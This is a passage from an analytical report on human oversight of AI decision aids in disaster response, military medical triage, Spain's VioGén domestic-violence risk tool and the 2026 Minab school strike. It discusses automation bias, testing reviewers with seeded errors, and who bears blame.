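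*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the tool's developers, explains that models trained on past disasters lose accuracy on a new one. HASTE therefore trains a small model for each disaster. An analyst marks some damaged and some intact buildings on the new satellite picture, and the software grades the rest. One round takes an hour or two. A quicker method needs only a few clicks and grades the other buildings in seconds, but it works only on buildings whose outlines are already in a database.

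Suppose an earthquake damages 1,000 buildings, and a map made this way marks 750 of them as damaged, along with 80 intact ones. Rescuers will waste some visits on the intact buildings, but the 250 missed buildings are the more dangerous error because rescuers have no reason to look there. HASTE calculates how much of each building looks damaged, so an analyst can lower the level that counts as damage. This finds more of the 250 but also sends rescuers to more intact buildings. A coordinator looking for survivors should usually accept that tradeoff, while an official estimating repair costs may not.

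Analysts using HASTE can test a map by grading a sample of buildings themselves, but they use the same satellite picture, so they will also miss a collapsed ground floor under an intact roof. Checks on the ground are more informative. After a tornado in Mississippi in 2023, a forerunner of HASTE found 80 per cent of the buildings that field teams recorded as damaged. An independent study of the map made after that year's earthquakes in Turkey found that it wrongly marked few health facilities as damaged but missed many that were.

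Drones take sharper pictures, but too many for experts to examine on the spot. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes software that graded damage to 415 buildings in 18 minutes after Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in 2024. Researchers inspected every result before emergency managers received it. At ten seconds a building, inspecting 415 results would take just over an hour, but inspecting results for a city of 20,000 buildings would take about 56 hours.

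People needed to check the results of the damage-mapping software. On disasters outside its training data, it scored 0.554 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.175. It did much worse when the building outlines did not line up with the picture, which a person can notice at a glance. Yet when Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster workers to use it, only one of the workers' questions was about how well it performed. The rest were about whether its output would fit their existing procedures. An agency therefore can't count on users to ask about errors, and should print on the map itself the share of damaged buildings the software misses.

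### Robots in burning buildings

The Copenhagen dispatchers often ignored good alerts, but people in a fire may follow a machine even when they have reason to doubt it. In an experiment from the 2010s, a robot guided volunteers to a meeting room, in some cases making obvious mistakes on the way. While they were completing a survey, smoke filled the hallway and set off the alarms. The robot then directed them away from the route they had come by and contrary to an emergency exit sign. Ninety-five per cent followed it or stood beside it. Some did so even though staff had told them earlier that it was broken. Most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did. Unlike the dispatchers, they had no training for the emergency and no procedure for disagreeing.

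Rotterdam's fire brigade already uses robots, mostly remote-controlled, for search and for extinguishing fires. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) consider a robot that makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a human operator, who can take any decision back from the robot. This reduces the operator's workload, but an overloaded operator may not notice if the robot wrongly treats a sensitive decision as routine.

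The same researchers later tested the idea on 72 people in a simulation, as they report in Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. The robots used formulas to calculate how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6. One formula covered sending firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim. If the building was too hot to be safe and the victim was far from the source of the fire, it came to:

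sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building collapses

With 40 minutes left, the result is 4.47. The robot that referred every decision above 3.5 to the person would refer this one, while the robot that referred only those above 5 would decide for itself.

The first robot left 71 per cent of decisions to people and the second only 19 per cent, but just 53 per cent of participants noticed any difference. The number of victims rescued hardly differed between the robots, so it didn't indicate how many decisions each left to people. Participants took back more decisions when the robot listed the possible consequences of each option, especially in the more sensitive cases. Most explanations work less well than this, but the participants were mostly in their twenties and early thirties, and their task was to move icons around a grid.

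In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts working under time pressure seldom used the explanations they had, though they later called them useful. They also felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences of their decisions appeared late. Rescue coordinators often face this delay, because they may not learn for days who died in the areas they left until last.

### Whose values decide who is treated first

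In triage, medics decide whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment to investigate whether medics would delegate these decisions to software that matches their priorities. The agency planned to begin with small units and move on to mass casualties (DARPA, 2022), but the second phase has extended the work to cybersecurity, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors.

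McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured how much weight each of 64 American military medical staff gave to four things: whether patients were to blame for what had happened, whether they belonged to the medic's own unit, the medic's own safety, and looking for more casualties instead of staying with the present ones. The participants then had to choose between software set to priorities like theirs and an unadjusted version, and they chose the adjusted one 85 per cent of the time. The match explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in their trust ratings. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes similar trials in October 2025, in which British medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI.

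These results show whom medics would trust, but not whom they should treat. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An unadjusted language model treated the thief first. When the researchers set it to value "moral desert", it treated the other person first because he had more "moral merit". A medic who shares that view might delegate to the second version, and the thief might die. In war, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so two of the four priorities, blame and unit, should not affect it. A medic with such a bias may sometimes overcome it, but software set to match that medic would apply the bias quickly and consistently, which is worse.

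Triage from the air adds the problem of bad measurements. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites a test in which software estimated heart rates from drone video with an average error of 14.3 beats a minute and got no reading in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected it. One protocol for aerial triage has a separate violet category for people who appear dead, because nobody can ethically declare them dead from a distance. A medic should likewise respond to "no reading" by going to check the person. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) reports a field trial of its system at a DARPA competition, but still lists "human-in-the-loop" mechanisms among future work. The EU classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, so the law there will require such mechanisms.

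### Choosing who receives aid

Officials have more time to decide on aid after the first days. Qehaja's *Better crisis data, faster recovery* explains that the UN Development Programme's RAPIDA assessments, used in Venezuela, help governments decide which roads to reopen and which hospitals to repair before fuller surveys are finished. Officials can correct these early priorities when the surveys arrive, if they have not already spent the whole budget.

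Damage is an imperfect measure of need. A family whose flat looks intact in satellite images may have lost its income and water supply. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that visibility to the system may gradually come to determine who is eligible for rescue. An agency can guard against this by keeping part of its aid for people who ask in person and by letting families challenge a refusal. If people are at risk of hunger, the agency should feed them while it considers their case, since it can correct an overpayment later.

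### Priorities set in advance

The main argument for making moral choices before a disaster is that there is little time to make them during one. Months before an earthquake, doctors, rescuers and residents can agree on priorities, such as saving the most lives, and on limits, such as visiting every district within 12 hours. They can also list exceptions that a person must decide, such as a collapsed building that contains chemicals. Software then ranks sites within those rules. This is a form of the prior control that van Diggelen and colleagues describe.

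Setting the rules in advance lets people object before anyone is trapped. The same rules then apply to rich and poor districts, and someone is accountable for them. In Copenhagen, a rule on how many unnecessary ambulances to accept for each additional cardiac arrest recognised would have meant that dispatchers didn't each have to guess.

But suppose the earthquake comes at ten on a Tuesday morning. The software estimates how many people are in each building from a census that records where they sleep. It estimates that a collapsed school with 300 children inside is empty, and sends every team to blocks of flats whose residents are at work. Nobody broke a rule, but nobody thought to put the school on the list of exceptions. Even a good planner who foresaw school hours would miss some other case, such as a cracked dam above the district ranked last.

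A longer list of exceptions helps only with cases that someone has imagined. Setting the software to pass on unusual cases is not enough either, because it would have to recognise the school as unusual, and it treats the school as just another empty building. The warning has to come from outside the system, for instance from a parent on the telephone. Somebody on duty must be able to take that call, move the school to the top of the list at once, and tell the other teams why.

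A person on the spot may also miss the school, and under stress may send the team to whoever is demanding help most loudly. Rules agreed in advance are therefore a sound default for rescue work, unless the coordinator has learned a fact that the software lacks. She is still needed to correct the ranking when the rules get a site wrong, and she has time to do so because she doesn't have to rank the 200 ordinary sites herself.

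### Two districts and twenty minutes

In an invented case, an earthquake strikes at night and one rescue team is free at dawn. The damage map ranks the Harbour district as worse hit than the Hillside district. In past disasters, such rankings were right 70 per cent of the time. The team will save ten people on average if it goes to the worse-hit district, and four if it goes to the other. Going straight to Harbour therefore saves 8.2 people on average (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4).

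The coordinator could spend 20 minutes telephoning clinics and fire stations in both districts. Suppose these calls identify the worse-hit district 90 per cent of the time, whichever it is. That would raise the average number of people saved to 9.4, but some people will die in those 20 minutes. If the delay means the team saves 5 per cent fewer people, checking first saves 8.9 on average and is worth the wait. If a fire is spreading and the delay means the team saves 15 per cent fewer, the average falls to 8.0, and the team should leave at once.

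She can also send the team towards Harbour and make the calls while it drives. Both districts are 20 minutes away, in opposite directions. About one time in three, the calls will point to Hillside, and the team will turn round and arrive 40 minutes late.

| Plan | People saved if 20 minutes costs 5% | If it costs 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Harbour without checking | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Check, then go | 8.9 | 8.0 |
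| Drive towards Harbour and check on the way | 9.1 | 8.5 |

The check is worth making because the map is often wrong. If the map were right 90 per cent of the time, calls that were no more reliable could not improve on it, because whenever the two disagreed, the map would be at least as likely to be right. The coordinator therefore needs to know, before the earthquake, how often the map has been right.

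The team sets off for Harbour. Fifteen minutes later a nurse in Hillside answers the phone and says that whole rows of houses have slid down the slope. Most of the houses were built without permits and were never in the database of outlines, so that part of the hill was blank on the map. The coordinator turns the team round. Nobody reaches Harbour until a second team arrives in the afternoon.

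## Testing whether the control is real

The coordinator turned her team round because she had learned something that wasn't on the map. An auditor can't tell from that one good decision how often she would do the same, or from a log of thousands of approvals with a name beside each. To find out whether a review works, the auditor has to learn what reviewers do when a recommendation is wrong.

### What an approval rate hides

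Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Two reviewers, Alvarez and Brandt, each review all 1,000, and each rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Alvarez | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 950 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations approved | 971 (97.1%) | 941 (94.1%) |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 40 | 10 |

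Their approval rates differ by three percentage points, but Brandt stops four times as many errors.

An auditor who knows how often the software is wrong can still use the approval rate to detect a bad review. Alvarez approved 971 recommendations, but only 950 of all those he received were correct, so he must have approved at least 21 wrong ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all. But frequent overrides do not prove that a review is good, because the operator may be overriding correct recommendations.

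### Better measures

In most real work, and especially in war, nobody knows for certain which recommendations were wrong. Testers get around this by placing deliberately wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, in an exercise to see whether reviewers catch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded errors that reviewers miss and the time each review takes. The proposal is meant for AI companies, but it suits any reviewer.

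The seeded errors should cover several ways control can fail. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a paper on weapons, says it can fail when controllers don't understand the system, trust it too much, or know too little about the surroundings. An army could test for the first with a barn of the kind its software often mistakes for a depot, for the second with a nomination scored at 97 per cent that the picture plainly contradicts, and for the third with a target next to a clinic that opened last month.

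A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error, so testers must also count the good recommendations that reviewers reject.

Review times are most useful when the auditor compares them with the difficulty of each case. Someone who reads the evidence will normally take longer over a crowded street than an empty field, so a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on both is probably not reading it. A reviewer can also look at a screen for ten minutes without checking anything, so a record of the evidence she opened is more useful than her review time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts about companies' accounts, each with one planted wrong figure, and could look up lines of the original statements. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The percentages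 don't apply to people, but people can't use evidence they haven't opened either.

Testers can also check whether decisions change when the evidence does, which is what the tracking condition requires. They could prepare two versions of the warehouse file that differ only in whether the drone picture shows cooking fires and children, and give each version to 30 captains. If 27 captains approve the strike in one group and 26 in the other, the picture is making no difference. The testers could then keep the picture the same and lower the score from 93 to 63 per cent. Some drop in approvals would be reasonable, because a score from well-tested software is also evidence. But if approvals halve when the score drops and stay the same when the picture shows families, the captains are following the score rather than the picture.

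People and software together should do better than either alone on the same cases, but often they don't. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. In the example above, the software alone would let all 50 errors through. Alvarez stops ten of them but loses 19 good recommendations, so he helps only if a wrong recommendation does at least about twice as much harm as losing a good one. There may be other reasons to keep him, but his employer should not count on him to catch errors.

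Catching an error also achieves little if somebody overrules the reviewer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. For example, an auditor could follow up 50 refusals. If the army struck 45 of those targets within a day without new evidence, the reviewers had little real power to refuse.

When reviewers catch few errors, the auditor has to find out why. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The auditor can give the same screens to the army's best analysts with no time limit. If they miss the errors too, the screens lack the evidence needed to detect them, and more training for the captains won't help.

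Testers need to return even after a good result, because a unit that does well just after its training may do badly a year later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

### How much 60 seeded errors can show

Suppose a unit's reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors, or 80 per cent. With 60 different errors of the same kind, they might have caught a few more or fewer by chance. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60), or about 5 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 70 to 90 per cent, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from one error in ten to three in ten. Halving the range would take four times as many seeded errors. Even a unit that catches all 60 may miss others,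 because reviewers who miss one error in 20 on average still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 60.

Results for individual reviewers are much less reliable. If 20 people share the 60 errors, each gets three. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors on average will miss at least two of her three about one time in ten, so even if all 20 are that good, two will typically look bad. The unit should therefore use the test to judge its screens, pace and training, not to rank people.

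Errors should also be about as rare in the exercise as in real work, because people who find one in every second case become suspicious. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a test with 60 errors needs 1,200 recommendations. At half an hour each, that is 600 hours of reviewing, or nearly four working days for a headquarters with 20 reviewers. The headquarters could spread the test over a year of exercises, but would then take a year to notice that its reviewers had got worse.

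### Seeding errors in live work

Airport security already uses seeded errors. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. A miss harms nobody because the weapon isn't actually in the bag.

A false target nomination, however, has real coordinates. If the captain misses the error, a later safeguard has to block the strike, and if that fails, people die because of the test. Captains who know about the safeguard may also approve nominations less carefully. A false face match points to a real man, and officers could be at his door before the testers intervene. In rescue work, a false report of a collapsed building could draw a team away from people who are still alive. An organisation should seed errors in live work only if it can be sure that a missed one will harm nobody, and few armies or rescue services can be sure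 of that.

Exercises are safer, and they can be fairly realistic if reviewers use their normal screens at the normal pace, with a superior waiting for the list. Reviewers should know that the exercise contains errors but not how many. However, everyone will still know that no lives are at risk, and the exercise will contain only errors that its designers thought of.

An organisation can also test its reviewers on real decisions by having a separate team check a random sample of past recommendations, without knowing which ones the original reviewers approved. If the team finds 30 wrong recommendations and the original reviewers had rejected 24 of them, that suggests the original reviewers catch about 80 per cent of errors. The true figure is probably lower, because both teams will miss the errors that are hardest to spot.

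### VioGén

Spain has used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, a police officer fills in a form about the man's behaviour, his past attacks and her circumstances. A formula weights the answers, adds them up and assigns a risk level, which determines her police protection. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. They can therefore correct an underestimate, which is the more dangerous mistake, but a woman whose risk the formula has overestimated keeps the extra protection until the next assessment.

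Officers seldom raise the risk level that VioGén assigns. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that they keep the software's level in 95 per cent of cases, though the figure comes from a 2014 publication. Eticas, which audits algorithms, also cites a suggestion that officers relied on the software more when the pandemic increased their workload. It concluded that VioGén was in practice an automated system with "minimal and inconsistent human oversight".

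The Interior Ministry never gave Eticas the data it requested, so the audit relied on interviews with women and lawyers and on court records of women killed by partners or former partners. Of 126 victims who had previously reported violence, 71 had received no protection order, and Eticas treated these as cases that VioGén had rated too low. But judges decide whether to issue these orders, and Eticas acknowledges that the records reflect the whole system, not just the algorithm. The records are therefore weak evidence about the algorithm's score and even weaker evidence about the officers who accepted it.

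A University of Valencia team had slightly better access. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, which mostly describes the system as it was in 2022, Martínez Garay (2025) judges VioGén effective but not transparent. The ministry's first data sample contained nothing on repeat attacks, and its second contained only a rough substitute. The team therefore relied on studies by researchers, most of whom were involved with the system. In one study, men again attacked 13.6 per cent of the women under police protection, compared with 38.7 per cent of a group of 194 without it. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of protection, because police had closed those 194 cases and then reopened them after a new complaint.

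The same studies show why it is hard to test a risk score by counting repeat attacks. If protection works, a woman whom the software correctly rated as in danger may never be attacked again, and her rating will look like a false alarm.

Failing to correct a low risk score can be fatal. In 2022 police in Madrid accepted VioGén's low-risk score for Lobna Hemid, and seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The article also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. The state can be liable for mistakes in assessing risk. Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* discusses a 2020 judgment in which Spain's National High Court ordered the ministry to pay compensation for a miscalculation.

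Spain's Interior Ministry introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The rules for using it, in the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect the following summer. They abolish the lowest risk level, "no appreciable risk", because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme. Under the rules, the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but officers still can't lower the level. They can only raise it, if they notice signs of danger that the form doesn't cover. The system does not use machine learning, so its formula does not change by itself.

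Dropping the old label makes the system less misleading, but it doesn't help officers recognise which women at the lowest level are in danger. Madrid's regional government has called for a review of VioGén-2's protocols because three of the last four women killed there had been rated low risk. Four deaths are too few to judge the system by. In 2021, 87 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels, so at least three of any four women would probably have had a low rating even if the ratings were unrelated to danger. Martínez, García and colleagues make a similar point about murdered women in Spain as a whole in *Policía predictiva*.

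Spain's Interior Ministry also has a committee that examines lethal cases. Such a committee can find out why an officer left a score unchanged before a killing, but it also needs to examine the cases of women who survived. Otherwise, it will miss the scores that officers were right to raise.

### Rare changes to a good score

Perhaps officers rarely change the score because it is usually right. Professor López-Ossorio, who has researched VioGén with the ministry, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it significantly reduces the bias in professionals' subjective judgements. British experience gives him some support. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police say, in describing their own domestic abuse tool, that officers cannot accurately assess the risk of future harm without help. LSE's Centre for Economic Performance points out that, under an older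 British checklist, some forces rated fewer than 10 per cent of cases as high risk and others more than 80 per cent. Real differences in danger are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Published studies allow a rough check of whether officers change too few scores at 5 per cent. In a study of 407 cases that Martínez Garay discusses, only three of the 211 women rated as having no appreciable risk (1.4 per cent) reported another attack within three months, so even officers with perfect foresight would have raised few of those scores. In a later study of 7,147 new reports, about 9 per cent of the women at the two lowest risk levels reported another attack within ten months, which makes 5 per cent look low. The override rate could therefore reflect either a good tool used by sensible officers or a weaker tool that officers trust too much.

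It matters more whether officers raise the right scores. The ministry could test this by giving officers pairs of training files that are identical except that one includes a warning sign missing from the form, such as the man having just rented a flat opposite the woman's. If officers raise the score much more often when the sign is present, they are adding their own judgement. If they hardly ever raise it in either version, the good results come from the software, and officers make the final decision in name only.

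### When to slow down or stop

Before an organisation sees any results, it should decide which ones would make it stop using a system. Spain's National Police have stopped using VeriPol, software for detecting false robbery reports, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). The Valencia report had criticised VeriPol's basic assumption that 57 per cent of reports of violent robbery were false. In 2022 police used it on 3,762 complaints and found 511 to be false, or 14 per cent. The two figures may not cover quite the same kinds of complaint, but if the police had agreed a limit in advance, someone would have had to stop and investigate such a gap.

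A targeting headquarters should start from the number of wrong approvals when it limits how many recommendations it reviews a day. If it reviews 320 a day, 5 per cent are wrong and reviewers miss 20 per cent of the errors, it approves about three wrong recommendations a day (320 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 3.2). That would be appalling if each one were a strike on a residential building, so a system can be unsafe even when reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors. If they catch only 60 per cent, the headquarters has to halve the flow to 160 a day to keep the number of wrong approvals the same.

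Suppose a headquarters has better software, and its commander has decided that catching 80 per cent of errors is enough. Its rules might be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer than 42 of 60 seeded errors | Halve the flow and test again within a month |
| They catch fewer than 30 | Suspend use |
| Approvals stay the same when civilians appear in the evidence | Suspend use |
| Reviews take less time than a proper check needs | Cut the flow the same day |
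| The software has a new version or covers a new area | Run at half flow until a test |
| Nobody has tested the review for six months | Suspend use until somebody does |

A unit that really catches 80 per cent of errors would fall below 42 only about one time in 50, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Other organisations may need different numbers. The last rule matters most, because without it a commander could avoid a bad result by never running the test.

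The officer on duty must be able to pause the system immediately, without asking permission. Restarting it should require someone more senior, who has seen the test results and whose performance is not judged by the number of targets. The auditor should report to that senior person rather than to the unit. Spain's rules make one director general responsible for how VioGén-2 operates, so an auditor has someone to approach. But an official who runs a system has reasons to keep it going, so an outside inspectorate should also be able to order its suspension.

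Whoever gives the order also has to say what replaces the software. A targeting headquarters can go back to targets its own analysts have found. If Spain suspended VioGén, officers would have to judge the danger unaided, and some women might lose protection they need. Treating every woman as at medium risk would be safer, but in 2021 it would have put almost eight times as many women at that level or above, probably far more than the police could protect. It would be more practical for a specialist officer to interview each woman before anyone sent her home with a low rating.

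## Investigating a wrongful attack: the school at Minab

Seeded errors can expose a weak review before anyone is hurt, but after a real disaster, investigators have to work back from the harm to the people who could have prevented it. The American strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how hard this can be. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the story comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

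### The strike

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school between 10.30 and 11.30 am on the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The first missile struck the lower floor. The second struck shortly afterwards, hitting the upper floor, where children had moved. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also hit 12 structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

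Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. According to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, and the local prosecutor 156. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Early American reports gave at least 165 (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026) or at least 175 (The Intercept, 2026). The UN figure seems the most reliable, since the mission had months to investigate and the Iranian prosecutor, who had no obvious reason to undercount, reached almost the same number.

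The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran had hit the school, but later said that old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame. The closest to an official confirmation came on 19 May, when Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the strike "correlated" with an American missile. An Israeli spokesperson had told Human Rights Watch that Israel was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area.

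### How the school stayed on the target list

Commercial satellite images show how the error began, so anyone can check it. The school stood on land that had been part of the IRGC compound. Walls and separate entrances seem to have cut it off from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from Bloomberg's September investigation, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

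The account of what happened next comes from unnamed officials. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, publicly criticised it in 2020.

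The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the walls and playground were already there. If both reports are right, the imagery showed a school, and the main problem was the label on the entry. People who trusted the label had little reason to look closely at the imagery.

*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) retells a CNN report that senior officers received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency". The Pentagon has not confirmed this. American doctrine also provides an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

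Maven, the software that combines intelligence and proposes targets, then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing at Minab. Palantir, which makes Maven, disputes that its software was at fault and told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data".

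No specialist in protecting civilians looked at the site, according to the same sources. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon started a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. One person could not have examined all 1,000 of the first day's targets, and even the full team might have missed the school, because each member would have had 100 targets to examine.

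Finally, somebody approved the strike. The Pentagon's general position is that commanders make these decisions, and retired general David Petraeus said in October that, in his opinion, a human had made the final call at Minab. Nobody has published the name of the person who approved the strike or what that person saw.

### Was it "humans, not AI"?

In March, Albergotti argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists were at fault. His sources, who included former military officials, said that the compound would have been on a list that staff had built up over decades, and that people would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have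 revealed the school.

In September, Bloomberg's sources described over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, put "Pentagon Blames AI" in his headline, but his article lists the same three failures. The UN mission's finding about the point of impact fits either explanation, since a missile aimed at a wrong database entry still hits its intended target.

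The March and September accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines. People created the false entry and left it uncorrected, and the software passed it on. Klare cites a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list, which could mean that Maven drew on the old human-made list. Albergotti seems right that the error began with people. But if staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, that was automation bias.

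A slower version of the same process might well have failed too, because reviewers had already had seven years to correct the entry. Checking the entry against another source would probably have caught the error. According to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times, the school had its own website and was active on social media. It also appeared in Iranian business listings.

If comparing a new satellite picture with the old one and searching the internet takes half an hour per target, 20 analysts could have checked all 1,000 targets in just over three days. Even if commanders had to open the war on a particular morning, they could have postponed strikes on unchecked fixed targets, such as this building, until the following week. If CNN's sources are right, speed did matter, because commanders knew the intelligence needed checking and chose not to wait.

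Software could also have done most of this work. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps. This could flag a school overnight. Albergotti's argument is strongest as a case for using AI in this way, to look for reasons not to attack. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

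### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and staff have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

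Erfan treats the new features as a fix for the gap that investigators found, and they may be. But a later improvement does not prove that the earlier version was defective, and American courts generally do not accept it as proof of fault.

The public information is probably the most valuable change, because it does not depend on the military's own records. But Maven still cannot correct the main database. A worse danger is that staff who wrongly expected Maven in February to catch stale data now have a better reason to expect it. Central Command could test this by labelling 60 known schools and clinics as barracks in a copy of the database, then counting how many of them Maven flags and how many the staff remove.

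Another incident in the same war shows what can go wrong when AI contributes to the intelligence itself. A report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026 said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began to plan a response. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the report was false and AI had played a part in it. If Maven checks a target against a document like that, the outputs of two pieces of software may match without anyone having looked at the ship or the building.

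### The unpublished inquiry

After a notable strike, the US military normally assesses the results in three stages. In the first two, staff check whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, and they finished both within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this review as of early July. His sources said that Central Command had also "locked down" interviews with the people involved, although commanders still attacking Iran could have learned from them.

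A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed an investigator from outside Central Command, and the official said this inquiry replaced the third stage because agencies involved in the strike should not investigate themselves. That is a good reason to keep those agencies from judging fault, but it does not explain why commanders could not learn quickly which kinds of database entry to distrust. Air forces often run two inquiries after a crash, one to prevent another crash and one to establish for the public what happened, and an army could do the same after a strike like this.

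The investigator submitted a first version of the report in April, and on 19 May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end". In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November.

### Who deserves blame

The analyst who recorded the change in 2019 deserves little or no blame, unless they knew that nobody would see the note. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, deserves more because it had known about the database's weaknesses for years. In its defence, the agency had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that even in 2017 he could barely find people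 for targeting posts, but he still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

Palantir did not write the false entry. Its share of the blame depends on what it told its customers. If it knew that staff expected Maven to detect stale data and that Maven did not reliably do so, it should have corrected them. The training material and the contract would help to show what Palantir knew and what it told its customers, but neither is public.

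The reviewers are the most likely moral crumple zone, since they handled the target last and probably had only minutes. They deserve serious blame only if they could see that the entry was old and had the time and authority to stop the attack. Senior commanders had far more time and authority, and they deserve the most blame if they read that the intelligence needed checking and approved the list anyway. The officials who set the pace and cut the civilian-protection staff are also responsible, even if they had never heard of Minab, because they should have expected more mistakes of this kind.

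### What the law can reach

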